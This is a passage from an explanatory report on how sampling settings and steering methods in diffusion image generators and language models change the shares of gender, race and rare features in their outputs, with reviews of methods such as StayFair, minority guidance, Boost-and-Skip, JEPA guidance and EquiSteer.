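Classifier-free guidance has no separate network to train, so StayFair changes the empty prompt instead. It shifts the empty prompt's encoding (the list of numbers the network receives in place of words) along the direction from "female" to "male", or the reverse. Because the sampler subtracts the score for the empty prompt, shifting it toward "male" pushes the outputs toward women. For each prompt, the developer generates images at several guidance scales, tries different shift sizes, and keeps the size that makes the group shares most stable across those scales.

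The table shows how far group shares varied across guidance scales, in percentage points. The first two rows are for classifier guidance on a model trained on celebrity portraits, and the others are for classifier-free guidance.

| What the researchers generated | Group | Ordinary guidance | StayFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces | Gender | 20.6 | 3.5 |
| Blond faces | Gender | 39.2 | 12.4 |
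| 33 occupations, FLUX.2 | Gender | 15.9 | 8.4 |
| 33 occupations, Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for gender balance | Gender | 19.3 | 9.4 |
| Occupations, Stable Diffusion 3 | Race (four groups) | 20.2 | 16.0 |

Image quality and the match to the prompt stayed about the same in the tests with text prompts. The improvement was much smaller for race than for gender. With four racial groups, one shift has to correct several changes at once, and the researchers chose its direction from the two groups whose shares moved most.

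Searching for the right shift for each prompt requires generating many images. A version that needs fewer images generates five at the lowest scale and five at the highest, then looks up a shift that worked for similar prompts. For prompts missing from its lookup table, this version reduced the average range on Stable Diffusion 3 from 9.9 to 8.6 points, while the full search reduced it to 7.8. Samples of five vary a lot, and a shift in the wrong direction can make the bias worse.

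### Why guidance amplifies male majorities more often

Myeongsoo Kim and colleagues also compared the lowest and highest guidance scales for 25 occupations with known workforce shares, using four wordings of the prompt for each. On FLUX.2, raising the scale increased the workforce majority's share of the generated images in 96.2% of the cases where that majority was male, but in only 39.6% of the cases where it was female. On Stable Diffusion 3, the two figures were much closer, at 75.0% and 70.8%.

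The researchers trace the asymmetry to the empty prompt. If the empty prompt produced equal numbers of women and men, guidance should leave an occupation's gender ratio unchanged when women make up 50% of its images at the lowest guidance scale. This neutral point was actually 63% on FLUX.2 and 61% on Stable Diffusion 3, so guidance can turn a slight female majority into a male one, as in the accountant example above. When the researchers shifted the empty prompt toward "male", the neutral points moved to 50% and 52%, and the asymmetry shrank. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the effect changed with it.

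They suggest that the developers may have rebalanced the training data toward women, though neither model's data is public. If so, an attempt to show more women overall led to more men in many occupations at the guidance scales people use. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the neutral point was on the male side of 50%.

Guidance had no consistent effect on racial representation either. As guidance on Stable Diffusion 3 increased, the majority group's share rose and a minority group's fell for "author", the reverse happened for "singer" and "scientist", and two groups' shares rose for "photographer". A developer therefore can't assume that lowering the guidance scale helps the smallest group.

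### What remains when the shares are stable

StayFair is meant to hold a group's share steady, not to make it fair. Myeongsoo Kim and colleagues measured total bias as the distance from 50% women. On FLUX.2, StayFair reduced the worst total bias across guidance scales, averaged over the occupations, from 44.3 to 36.0 points. At the worst scale, the average occupation therefore showed one gender in about 94% of its images under ordinary guidance and 86% under StayFair. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the worst total bias fell only from 32.5 to 30.8 points, partly because the tests on that model didn't include the low scales where guidance has most of its effect.

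In the workforce figures that the researchers used, the larger gender makes up less than 86% of workers in 19 of 25 occupations, so most of the occupations are less skewed than FLUX.2's average of 86%. Holding FLUX.2's shares steady does not bring them closer to those figures or to an equal split.

Rahman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a separate audit of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They scored images for masculine appearance on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the largest distance from 0.5 across guidance scales. A model passed if this distance was clearly below 0.1. For lawyers, the interval for the distance fell from 0.37–0.47 under ordinary guidance to 0.16–0.26 with StayFair. For librarians, who nearly all looked like women, it fell only from 0.41–0.51 to 0.34–0.44. The model failed on both prompts with and without StayFair, and the result for scientists was inconclusive either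 way.

To save time, Rahman and colleagues calculated these intervals from predictions rather than finished images. They trained a small network to predict how the score would develop, then drew 1,000 predictions per setting. The predictions matched real outputs to within sampling error in 18 of 24 tests, and directly generated images showed the same pattern for the three prompts. The intervals are probably too narrow because they leave out the small network's errors. The audit also used only one prompt per occupation, and the librarian prompt described a "friendly" person in a "cozy library", which may itself have made images of women more likely.

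Correcting only the model bias, by contrast, can leave the shares dependent on the guidance scale. The fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the table was trained for gender balance at w = 7.5, and its shares drifted by 19.3 points across scales. When Myeongsoo Kim and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a random scale for each batch of images, the drift fell to 12.0 points, but the average total bias rose from 14.1 to 16.5 points. Adding StayFair to the original fine-tuned model reduced the drift to 9.4 points and left the average total bias almost unchanged. Reducing both kinds of bias may therefore need two separate corrections.

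### Minority regions in the starting noise

Many samplers add no fresh noise, so the prompt and the starting noise fully determine the image. Some starting points lead to a female CEO and others to a male one. Eunji Kim and colleagues asked whether the points that lead to the minority lie close together, using what they call a mode test:

1. Ask Stable Diffusion for pictures of female CEOs.
2. Add noise to these pictures until they look like ordinary starting noise.
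3. Remove the noise again, but with the neutral prompt "A photo of a CEO".

The researchers generated 1,000 images for each of four occupations. The minority gender appeared more often than in ordinary sampling, and they concluded that the starting points that produce it form "minority regions" instead of being scattered at random.

If 3% of random starting points produce an image of a woman, these regions contain 3% of the probability, whether they are clustered or scattered. The test therefore doesn't show that the regions are larger than the model's outputs suggest. Clustering would still be useful, because a developer who knew where the regions were could start there instead of generating extra images and discarding them.

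The result also has a simpler possible explanation. The noising formula gives the original picture a very small but nonzero weight at the last step, so the noisy image may keep a faint trace of the woman that the network could use. To rule this out, researchers could choose starting points from pure noise, using a rule fixed in advance, and count how many lead to images of women.

Eunji Kim and colleagues next tried weakening the prompt. Lowering the guidance scale reduced the majority's share, but the images matched the prompt less well. Adding random noise to the prompt's encoding in the early steps had the same drawback, and some "doctors" no longer looked like doctors. The noise also increased the gender skew in images of teachers from Stable Diffusion XL, a newer version of the model. Weakening the prompt moves the shares toward those the model produces without a prompt, which helps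 only if the unprompted shares are closer to the target. The team's final method instead specifies the attribute by adding a "female" or "male" direction to the encoding.

### Sampling settings in language models

In language models, the temperature and the cutoff for unlikely words, usually called top-p, can also change how often a minority feature appears. Suppose a model is about to write a pronoun for an engineer and gives "he" a probability of 62%, "they" 31% and "she" 7%. The table shows what the two settings do to these words, alone and together (in general, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/temperature before rescaling):

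| Setting | "he" | "they" | "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, all words kept | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| Top-p of 90% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 71% | 26% | 3% |
| Temperature 0.7, then top-p of 95% | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 54% | 34% | 13% |

At temperature 1, a top-p of 95% would keep "she", because "he" and "they" together reach only 93%. Lowering the temperature before applying top-p raises their total to about 97%, so the cutoff excludes "she". Such a combination is realistic, since *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of biases that language models don't mention in their reasoning, used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 95% for all seven models it tested. Some models don't let auditors vary these settings. For example, OpenAI's reasoning models accepted only a temperature of 1, according to the same study.

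A temperature above 1 makes "she" more common, but it pulls all words toward equal probability rather than toward a fair share for each group. It also makes nonsensical words more likely. If a model gives "she" a probability of 0.1%, a moderate increase in temperature won't make much difference.

Experiments on whole answers show mixed effects. *DAIQ* (2025) tested whether language models infer a person's demographic attributes from a question. Defaults such as male, White and urban persisted at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so temperature can't have caused the defaults seen at that setting. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) found that the pronouns chosen by OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B changed modestly with temperature. When no gendered pronoun appeared earlier in the text, the link between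 the model's choices and cultural stereotypes weakened as the temperature rose, which is consistent with the answers only becoming more random.

Computer code can be biased by treating people differently according to a protected attribute. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the rate of biased code from about 51% to 43% for Llama-3.1-8B, but hardly changed it for Qwen3-8B, a model with built-in reasoning. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found no single temperature that minimised bias for all of its models, and bias often switched between rising and falling as the temperature increased.

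Wider sampling can increase bias. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on statements about Nepali society. Raising top-p from 30% to 85% or more increased average agreement with biased statements from 0.364 to 0.414, but hardly changed bias in the models' own completions. One possible reason is that agreeing was often the less likely answer, and wider sampling makes unlikely outputs more common, whether they express prejudice or represent minority groups.

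More varied answers may also fail to match the variety among real people. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared language models' answers with those of demographic groups. When the researchers told Phi-3 to answer as a member of a given group, raising the temperature made its answers more varied, but they remained too uniform even at the highest settings. The temperature also affected how many answers were unusable, and the researchers chose 0.9 as a compromise.

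## Experiments with samplers that seek rare images

Changing the guidance scale or the number of steps shifts group shares as a side effect. Other researchers design samplers specifically to produce unusual images. Most of this work comes from Soobin Um, Jong Chul Ye and their colleagues, including the two papers with the fairness remark discussed earlier. The experiments test whether a sampler can bring out rare features that a network has learned but seldom generates.

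### Steering away from the typical

The line began in 2022 with *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-Density Regions Using Diffusion Models*, by Sehwag and colleagues. They started with a generator that draws a requested class and a classifier that recognises the class in noisy images. They then reversed the sign of ordinary classifier guidance, adding this term to the score:

−w · ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

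The generator still receives the label "bald eagle", but the guidance pushes the image toward eagles that the classifier is less likely to recognise. If the push were too strong, the image would no longer show an eagle or would not look like a plausible photograph. Sehwag and colleagues therefore trained another network to tell real images from synthetic ones and used it to keep the outputs realistic.

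Singh, Verma and Ojha (2026), in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models*, dropped the extra network. Their sampler keeps the reversed push and adds a second one, which moves the model's current guess of the finished image back toward the class. Strengthening the reversed push makes the images more varied but less realistic, and strengthening the second does the opposite. They report better recall at a similar FID for images of 64 by 64 pixels. For larger images, their evidence is example pictures from a few classes.

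Reversed guidance could change group shares, but it has no target share. In the earlier example, f was 0.6 for every image of a man and 0.4 for every image of a woman, so the model learned a 60% share of men for the prompt. Reversed guidance would lower that share to 50% at w = 1 and to 40% at w = 2. A developer would have to count the men and women in the outputs to choose w.

### Scoring an image by what denoising removes

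A classifier may find an eagle hard to recognise because the picture is blurry, not because the eagle is unusual. Um and colleagues wanted a measure of rarity that didn't depend on class labels, so they used the denoiser's bias toward common features. Their method, minority guidance, has five steps:

1. Add heavy noise to a real training image and have the diffusion model guess the clean image in a single step.
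2. Measure how far the guess is from the original. This distance is the image's minority score.
3. Sort the training images into levels, from the lowest scores to the highest.
4. Train a classifier to predict an image's level from a noisy version of it.
5. When generating, choose a high level and add the classifier's gradient to the score, as in ordinary classifier guidance.

The earlier two-point dataset, with 95% of its points at −1 and 5% at +1, shows why the minority score can detect rarity. With a noise variance of 4 and squared error as the distance, the average score is about 0.02 for majority points and 3.2 for minority points. The denoiser usually outputs a value near −1, so its error is small for majority points and large for minority points.

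Real images can also score highly for other reasons. When the minority score uses squared error, it equals the network's error in predicting the noise, multiplied by a constant. Fine detail is hard to recover from heavy noise even if it is common, so a cluttered room will tend to score higher than a bare one. High-scoring portraits in CelebA showed eyeglasses and hats, but high-scoring bedrooms mostly had more objects.

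### How the papers measure success

The papers use several measures of rarity that don't depend on the diffusion model's own score. All of them first turn each image into a list of features, so that similar images lie close together. AvgkNN is the average distance from an image to its k nearest neighbours. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of images around an image with the density around its neighbours. If a group of portraits is varied and evenly spread out, its members can have a high AvgkNN but an ordinary LOF, because their neighbours are just as isolated. Neither measure uses information about social groups.

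To test whether the outputs resemble real rare images, Um and colleagues selected the real images with the highest AvgkNN and used only those as the reference for precision, recall and clean FID (cFID), a version of FID that standardises how images are resized. A low cFID here means the outputs resemble the rarest part of the dataset. A generator that copied CelebA's proportions perfectly would still score poorly, because most of its portraits would be typical.

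On CelebA, minority guidance lowered cFID from 75.05 to 26.98. An adapted version of an earlier method by Sehwag and colleagues achieved nearly the same improvement, reaching 27.97. The method had to be adapted because the CelebA generator takes no class labels, so this is an imperfect test of the original. Minority guidance also raised recall from 0.23 to 0.34 but lowered precision from 0.97 to 0.89, meaning that somewhat fewer outputs looked like real rare portraits.

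The gains were less consistent on other data. For bedrooms, cFID fell from 62.83 to 41.52, but recall also fell, from 0.16 to 0.10. The generated bedrooms were closer to the rare ones overall but covered less of their variety. The researchers also tested 13,640 brain scan slices, in which the rare images showed degenerative conditions such as brain shrinkage. For these scans, cFID fell only from 21.71 to 19.73, although recall rose from 0.37 to 0.47. The network that computes these features was trained on everyday photographs, so it may measure brain scans poorly.

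A lower cFID doesn't measure how many more people with minority attributes, such as eyeglasses, the sampler drew. When Um and colleagues steered the generator with CelebA's own labels for these attributes, the cFID was 51.66, much worse than with minority guidance. The rarest portraits by AvgkNN must therefore differ from typical ones in many other ways, perhaps in pose, lighting or background.

### Removing the extra classifier

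Training the classifier for minority guidance is expensive. For ImageNet photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, it took 40 days of computing on one V100, an older Nvidia processor, according to Um and Ye. Their self-guided sampler avoids this cost by calculating rarity during generation:

1. Use the diffusion model to guess the finished image from the current noisy one.
2. Add noise to that guess and have the model guess again.
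3. Measure the difference between the two guesses.
4. Change the noisy image in the direction that makes the difference larger.

In effect, the sampler multiplies an image's probability by e raised to the power of this difference. If two images start out equally probable and the difference is larger by 1 for one of them, the sampler should be about 2.7 times as likely to produce that image.

On CelebA, self-guided sampling lowered cFID to 18.57, with a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.48. The strength of the guidance needs careful control. In one test, constant guidance gave a cFID of 34.01 but a precision of only 0.56. Weakening the guidance toward the end of sampling raised precision to 0.87 and worsened cFID only slightly, to 37.78. Strong guidance toward novelty seems to interfere with the refinement of details that happens late in sampling.

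This approach brought only modest gains in text-to-image models, so Um and Ye, in *Minority-Focused Text-to-Image Generation via Prompt Optimization*, developed MinorityPrompt, a version that changes the prompt's encoding. If the user types "A portrait of a dog", the method adds a placeholder at the end and leaves the user's own words alone. At some of the sampling steps, it adjusts the numbers that represent the placeholder to make the image harder to reconstruct. The first guess uses the extended prompt and the second uses the original one, which steers generation toward images that are unusual for that prompt rather than in general.

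The supplement to *Minority-Focused Text-to-Image Generation via Prompt Optimization* (2024) explains that the calculation leaves out classifier-free guidance because guided guesses may not resemble any real image. The researchers also tested a simpler version that used guided guesses and lacked two other refinements. Its images were as improbable as the full method's, at 0.92 on the paper's scale, where lower means less probable. But they scored −0.19 on ImageReward, a model that predicts which images people prefer, while the full method's scored 0.28, so an improbable image may simply be a bad one.

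In the main test, which used 10,000 captions and Stable Diffusion 1.5, the probability measure fell from 1.04 with ordinary sampling to 0.90 with MinorityPrompt. Recall hardly changed, from 0.63 to 0.62, so the less probable outputs did not cover more of the variety in real photographs. On SDXL-Lightning, a model that needs only four steps, recall rose from 0.61 to 0.66 while precision fell from 0.53 to 0.48.

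### Changing only the start

The self-guided methods need no extra training, but they make each image slower to generate. *Boost-and-Skip* (Um, Kim and Ye, 2025) got similar results without any rarity score. Its sampler starts from noise with a larger variance than usual, skips some of the earliest steps, and then runs normally.

Both changes matter, as a simple case shows. Suppose the data are single numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the starting noise has variance γ² instead of 1. With an exact score, the variance of the outputs is

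1 + αₜ · (γ² − 1)

where αₜ belongs to the step at which sampling begins. Normally αₜ is almost zero there. If it is 0.0001 and γ² is 4, the output variance is 1.0003, so the wider noise has practically no effect. If the sampler skips ahead to a step where αₜ is 0.1, the output variance becomes 1.3, and extreme values appear more often.

In the two-point dataset, starting from almost pure noise gives the minority its usual 5%, with or without the boost. If the sampler starts where the noise variance is 4, ordinary starting noise raises the minority to about 8%, and noise boosted to four times the usual variance raises it to about 15%. The minority gains because it lies far from the centre of the data. If a rare group lay between two common ones, wider starting noise would make it even rarer. Boost-and-Skip favours images far from the centre, which may be there for reasons other than rarity.

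The experiments confirmed that the two changes work best together. In one set of tests, ordinary sampling had a cFID of 84.98. Boosting alone lowered it only to 81.75, and skipping alone lowered it to 55.15 but reduced recall from 0.14 to 0.06. Together they lowered cFID to 23.56. The usable range was narrow, however. Raising γ² from 4 to 9 increased cFID to 219 and reduced precision to 0.05, which means almost none of the outputs looked real.

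The method also needs a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, because this noise gradually corrects the errors introduced by the unusual start. Many text-to-image systems use samplers that add no fresh noise and so preserve those errors, which limits the method's practical use.

Um and colleagues compared the cost of these methods on ImageNet photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, using one A100 processor:

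| Sampler | cFID to rare images | Seconds per image | Classifier training | Memory per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.37 | 0.99 | none | 86 MB |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 11.37 | 2.75 | over 16 days | 187 MB |
| Minority guidance | 12.47 | 2.27 | over 16 days | 184 MB |
| Self-guided | 11.24 | 2.80 | none | 387 MB |
| Boost-and-Skip | 12.68 | 0.98 | none | 86 MB |

The four rare-image samplers differ much more in compute than in cFID. Boost-and-Skip achieves about 80% of the largest improvement with no extra compute. On CelebA, its cFID was 19.79, close to self-guided sampling's 18.57, but its precision was lower, at 0.77.

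### Rare for the model or rare in the world

Most of these samplers look for images that are improbable under the generator itself. Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, object that this makes rarity depend on one training set and on the model's own errors. A dog against a white background may be rare in a particular generator's training data, but it is not an unusual picture. Their objection is more credible because Um also worked on the earlier methods.

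Their answer is to take the measure of rarity from a separate vision model that has seen far more images. They use DINOv2, which learned from 142 million images, and treat it as a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). Models of this type learn by predicting an internal representation of one image, or part of an image, from another. Earlier research had found that such a model responds more strongly to small changes in an image when it has seen many similar ones. The JEPA score measures this response:

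JS(x) = Σ log σᵢ(x)

Each σᵢ, a singular value of the Jacobian matrix, measures how much the model's representation changes when the image changes slightly in a certain direction. A low score indicates a rare image.

Calculating the full score at every step would take too long, so JEPA guidance estimates it from only the largest values, three for CelebA and nine for Stable Diffusion. At every third step, it predicts the finished image, scores the prediction and adjusts the sample to lower that score. Guidance starts after the first fifth of sampling because earlier predictions are too blurry for DINOv2. The delay also lets the prompt determine the main content first. As with other corrections that start late, this may limit how much the method can help social groups.

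The choice of measure changes which images count as rare. In CIFAR-10, 60% of the rarest images by the JEPA score were birds and 24% were planes, including many ostriches and stealth aircraft, while the rarest images by AvgkNN were spread over many classes. In ImageNet, AvgkNN tended to select familiar objects in odd settings, such as an eagle near a construction crane. The JEPA score more often selected odd objects or behaviour, such as misshapen lemons and mating eagles.

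The definition of rarity also changes which samplers appear to work. The table shows cFID for CelebA portraits, measured against the rarest real portraits by each definition. The two columns come from separate papers, so only the order within each column matters.

| Sampler | Rarest by AvgkNN | Rarest by JEPA score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.4 | 12.1 |
| Sehwag and colleagues (adapted) | 28.3 | 61.6 |
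| Minority guidance | 27.3 | 58.3 |
| Self-guided | 18.6 | 61.8 |
| Boost-and-Skip | 19.8 | 67.1 |
| JEPA guidance | not tested | 8.5 |

By the JEPA definition, all four earlier methods moved the portraits further from the rare ones than ordinary sampling did. On ImageNet, they also had a worse cFID than ordinary sampling, though three of the four lowered the average JEPA score. Park and Um conclude that the earlier methods can't produce images that are rare in the world. But JEPA guidance has an advantage in this comparison because it optimises the same score that selected the reference images. The earlier methods had a similar, though less direct, advantage in the first column. The results show that the two definitions conflict, but not which is right.

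DINOv2 also learned from a collection of images, so a group that this collection under-represents could appear rare even if the group is large. Park and Um describe "African-American baseball players" among their unusual results. A low score for such a picture would reflect DINOv2's training images, not the number of such players. Using a larger dataset answers the objection that rarity depends on one small training set, but the larger dataset is still a sample of the world's images.

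JEPA guidance is also slow. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, it took 10.4 seconds per image, compared with 12.4 for MinorityPrompt, 7.2 for self-guided sampling and 1.5 for ordinary sampling.

### Training a classifier on the rare images

The fairness remark in the first two papers concerned images used as training data, and three of the papers tested this. Each trained a standard image classifier to recognise CelebA's 40 attributes, first on real portraits alone and then on real portraits plus generated ones, which another classifier had labelled. The table shows averages over three training runs. F1 combines precision and recall. Here, precision is the fraction of the trained classifier's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the fraction of true cases that it finds.

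| Training data | Accuracy | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real portraits only | 0.898 | 0.746 | 0.815 | 0.710 |
| + 50,000 from ordinary sampling | 0.897 | 0.742 | 0.808 | 0.711 |
| + 50,000 from self-guided sampling | 0.903 | 0.757 | 0.822 | 0.724 |
| + 50,000 from Boost-and-Skip | 0.902 | 0.755 | 0.819 | 0.723 |
| + 30,000 from JEPA guidance | 0.902 | 0.775 | 0.824 | 0.731 |

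The rarer generated portraits improved recall by one or two percentage points, while ordinary ones didn't help. This is the best evidence in these papers that rare images have a practical use. But the improvements are small, and the papers don't report how much results varied between runs, so it is hard to say which differences are larger than chance would produce.

The F1 of 0.775 for JEPA guidance may not be comparable with the others. It equals the F1 calculated from that row's average precision and recall. In every other row, the same calculation gives a value 0.013 or 0.014 higher than the reported F1, as would happen if the researchers had calculated F1 for each attribute and then averaged. Calculated that way, the F1 for JEPA guidance would be about 0.76, only slightly better than self-guided sampling. JEPA guidance still has the highest precision and recall in the table, and it used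 fewer images.

The main limitation for fairness is that these results are averages over all 40 attributes. A classifier could improve on hats and get worse at recognising older people without the average showing it. The results also don't show whether the classifier made fewer mistakes for any social group. Because another classifier labelled the generated portraits, that classifier's errors on unusual faces became part of the training data.

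### Whether more under-represented people appear

None of the papers that introduce these samplers includes the share of any social group in its main results. The features they describe as rare in portraits are mostly eyeglasses and hats, and their other tests use bedrooms, animals and objects. A sampler could do well in all of these tests without generating any more images of people from under-represented groups.

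Two papers mention social groups. Um and Ye write that MinorityPrompt often counteracts demographic bias, for example when a model associates "man" with youth and "woman" with being White. Park and Um point to elderly women in military uniform, men with long hair, and the Black baseball players. Both papers support these observations with sample pictures, which show that such outputs can occur but not how often.

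A later paper, *KG-FairDiff* (2026), counts faces by demographic group to compare MinorityPrompt with its own method, which rewrites prompts. The researchers generated 10 images for each of 100 prompts covering 50 occupations, then classified the faces by race, gender and age. One of their measures is the distance between the overall group shares and an equal split, so a negative change is an improvement. MinorityPrompt changed this distance by −0.0037 for race, +0.0028 for gender and −0.0189 for age. The prompt-rewriting method changed it by −0.1396 for race, nearly 40 times as much.

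With about 1,000 images per condition, the changes for race and gender could easily be due to chance, so the gender result is better read as no detectable effect than as an increase in bias. Age improved more than race or gender, which gives some support to what Um and Ye saw in their samples. The researchers had an interest in the success of their own method, MinorityPrompt, and tested it only with Stable Diffusion. Even so, these measurements are much better evidence on group shares than a selection of pictures, and they suggest that seeking improbable images does little to balance race or gender.

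That result is unsurprising because an image can be improbable without showing a rare group, as in the earlier example of a face in front of a crowded bookshelf. A sampler could therefore produce improbable images by changing the backgrounds instead of the people.

The samplers might still increase variety within a group, which a count of each group's share of the images would not detect. One model described earlier gave a beard to every Middle Eastern man in an inspected sample, and JEPA guidance could conceivably help with such a problem because it steers generation toward unusual appearance. To test this, researchers would have to request the group explicitly and measure how much its members differ, with and without the sampler. Higher overall recall would not be sufficient evidence, because recall doesn't separate variety among people from variety in their surroundings.

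Evidence about how people respond to these images is also limited. Park and Um asked 31 participants to compare pairs of images made from the same prompts. Participants found JEPA guidance's image more unusual than the ordinary one 81% of the time, and preferred it for quality and match to the prompt 47% of the time. When the alternative was MinorityPrompt's image, they found JEPA guidance's more unusual 77% of the time and preferred it 66% of the time. These percentages are consistent with each person judging only five pairs per comparison. Participants noticed the unusual content and didn't find the images much worse, but the study didn't test whether the images change stereotypes or how members of a depicted group feel about them.

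### Using the same controls in reverse

Four of the papers warn that someone could use their sampler to suppress minority features. Each sampler has a setting that reverses its effect. In minority guidance, the user chooses a low level instead of a high one. In self-guided sampling and JEPA guidance, the user reverses the sign of the guidance. In Boost-and-Skip, the user starts from noise with a smaller variance than usual.

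The risk is real, at least for unusual images in general. When Um and colleagues steered toward the lowest level and increased the guidance scale, the outputs became concentrated among the most typical images. The papers did not measure whether this would also reduce the share of a particular social group, or whether steering toward higher levels would increase it, so both effects are equally uncertain.

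The first three papers warn of deliberate misuse, but a developer who tuned a sampler only for attractive, realistic images might also suppress rare features without noticing. Um and colleagues found that starting from narrower noise could improve image quality, and ordinary guidance already trades variety for quality in a similar way. FID against a representative set of real images would reveal a large loss of variety, but a feature found in 0.05% of the data could disappear with almost no effect on the score.

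## Experiments that correct group shares, with and without retraining

Developers can choose an attribute, set a target share for each group and steer a model's outputs toward those shares, rather than search for improbable images. They can do this while a trained model generates images, by changing the prompt or the signals inside the network. They can also change the model's weights so that it produces the target shares without these adjustments.

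### Rewriting the prompt

The simplest correction adds the group to the prompt. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, developed a version called target-based prompting:

1. The user chooses a target, such as equal shares or the real-world figures for a country.
2. If the target requires figures, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o supplies them, with sources and a confidence score.
3. The system writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian".
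4. It divides the images among these prompts in proportion to the target.

In the paper's example, GPT-4o gave the shares of doctors as 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. For 100 images, the system would use the four prompts 55, 20, 6 and 19 times. If GPT-4o finds no reliable figures, the system aims for equal shares of the six skin types on the dermatological Fitzpatrick scale.

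The researchers tested 30 occupations on a photorealistic version of Stable Diffusion, generating 50 images per occupation for each target. Without a correction, the two darkest skin types appeared in under 2% of images for high-status occupations, such as judge and surgeon, and in over 48% for low-status ones, such as janitor. When the target was equal shares for the groups that GPT-4o listed, these skin types appeared in 30% of images for high-status occupations.

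Nizam and Davis measured imbalance by sorting the images into light, medium and dark skin and adding up the squared differences between each group's share and one third. This error is 0 for a perfect balance and 0.67 if every image falls into one group. With the correction, the average error fell from 0.129 to 0.030. It also fell on three other generators, for example from 0.147 to 0.013 on SDXL Turbo. The uncorrected average may be too low, because the paper gives an error of 0.179 for high-status occupations, while the shares it reports for them imply at least 0.23.

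Two older prompt methods made the balance worse than no correction. EntiGen, which adds fixed phrases to the prompt, had an average error of 0.378, and 93% of its images for low-status occupations showed dark skin. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions mention dark skin more often than light skin, so the model responds strongly to descriptions of dark skin and weakly to descriptions of light skin. Their own method is vulnerable to the same problem because it controls how many prompts name each group, but not what the model generates from them. Its occupation prompts also name races, while the evaluation measures skin tone, so an equal split of prompts may not produce an equal split of skin tones.

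*KG-FairDiff* relies more on the language model. It retrieves relevant entries from a collection of about 1,200 facts about stereotypes and cultures, and GPT-4o uses them to rewrite the prompt. A second call to GPT-4o scores the result, and the process repeats up to five times until the score is high enough. On Stable Diffusion, this raised the effective number of groups defined by race, gender and age together by 8.8, compared with 0.7 for MinorityPrompt. The effective number is how many equally common groups would be just as varied.

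However, a face detector found 395 fewer faces after the rewriting, which could itself have changed the measured shares. The paper also reports that some results got worse on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Gemini 3 Pro, and suggests that safety filters interfered and cultural details in the prompts conflicted.

Prompt rewriting works even on systems whose weights are secret. Users can undo a rewrite only if the company shows them the new prompt.

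### Steering activations inside the network

An image generator's cross-attention layers combine the prompt with the unfinished image. Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSteer*, compared the outputs of these layers for pairs of contrasting prompts and obtained a direction for each group, such as "male" or "female". Their method uses these directions during generation:

1. At the first step, it checks whether the prompt already specifies the attribute. If so, it does nothing.
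2. Otherwise, it picks a group at random, with equal probability for each.
3. It removes the part of each layer's output that lies along any of the group directions.
4. It adds the direction for the chosen group, as strongly as prompts that name the group usually express it.

If c is a layer's output, the columns of U span the group directions, s is the direction for the chosen group and α is the strength, the new output is

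c′ = (I − UUᵀ) · c + α · s

Suppose an output has two numbers, one for gender and one for occupation, and is (3, 5) partway through generating a picture of a male CEO. Removing the gender part gives (0, 5). Adding the chosen group then gives (2, 5) for a man or (−2, 5) for a woman, regardless of which gender the model would otherwise have generated.

The researchers generated 1,000 images for each of eight occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5. With the correction, the average distance from an equal split of men and women fell from 40.3 to 5.1 percentage points. Men's share of the nurses rose from 0.7% to 43.2%, and women's share of the technicians rose from 0.7% to 37.5%. On two newer generators, the distance fell from 38.1 to 7.5 points (SDXL) and from 47.3 to 9.7 points (SANA). These group counts came from another network. The researchers also used labels from GPT-4o, which they had checked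 against two people's labels, and found equal or larger improvements.

Because the choice is random, images can be corrected one at a time, but small batches will still vary. Even if the steering always worked, only about a quarter of ten-image batches would contain exactly five women.

The correction transferred fairly well to prompts the researchers had not used to set it up. On SDXL, the remaining gap was 10.0 points for paraphrased prompts and 12.0 for long descriptions. The correction worked least well on SANA with more complex prompts, including scenes with two subjects, reducing the gap only from 29.5 to 15.5 points.

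Gaintseva and colleagues also corrected gender, race, age and body type together. On SDXL, the remaining gaps were 1.2 points for gender, 4.7 for race, 15.8 for age and 16.2 for body type. These separate figures don't show whether groups defined by two attributes, such as old women, are balanced. A set of images could have equal numbers of women and men, and equal numbers of young and old people, even if every old person were a man.

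The correction hardly changed the quality of images generated from 30,000 captions of everyday scenes. CMMD, which measures distance from real photographs (lower is better), was 0.519 with the correction and 0.532 without it. This is good evidence that the correction does little harm to ordinary requests, but weaker evidence about the quality of the portraits it was designed to change.

### Adjusting the prompt's encoding during generation

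*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) adjusts the prompt's encoding without changing its words. The method, text embedding steering, assigns each image a target group. At some denoising steps, it uses CLIP, a network that scores how well images match texts, to check whether the model's current guess of the finished image looks more like "a male person" or "a female person". It then changes the encoding to bring the next guess closer to the target. A second term in the calculation keeps the image close to the original prompt, so that a female doctor still looks like a doctor.

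The team generated 600 images of six professions with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and repeated this five times. Their measure of imbalance fell from 0.85 to 0.26 for gender and from 0.63 to 0.15 for race. In a separate test, a single adjustment near the start lowered the gender imbalance only from 0.82 to 0.81, while repeated adjustments lowered it to 0.29. This is consistent with Khilar's result that later, uncorrected steps undo part of an early correction.

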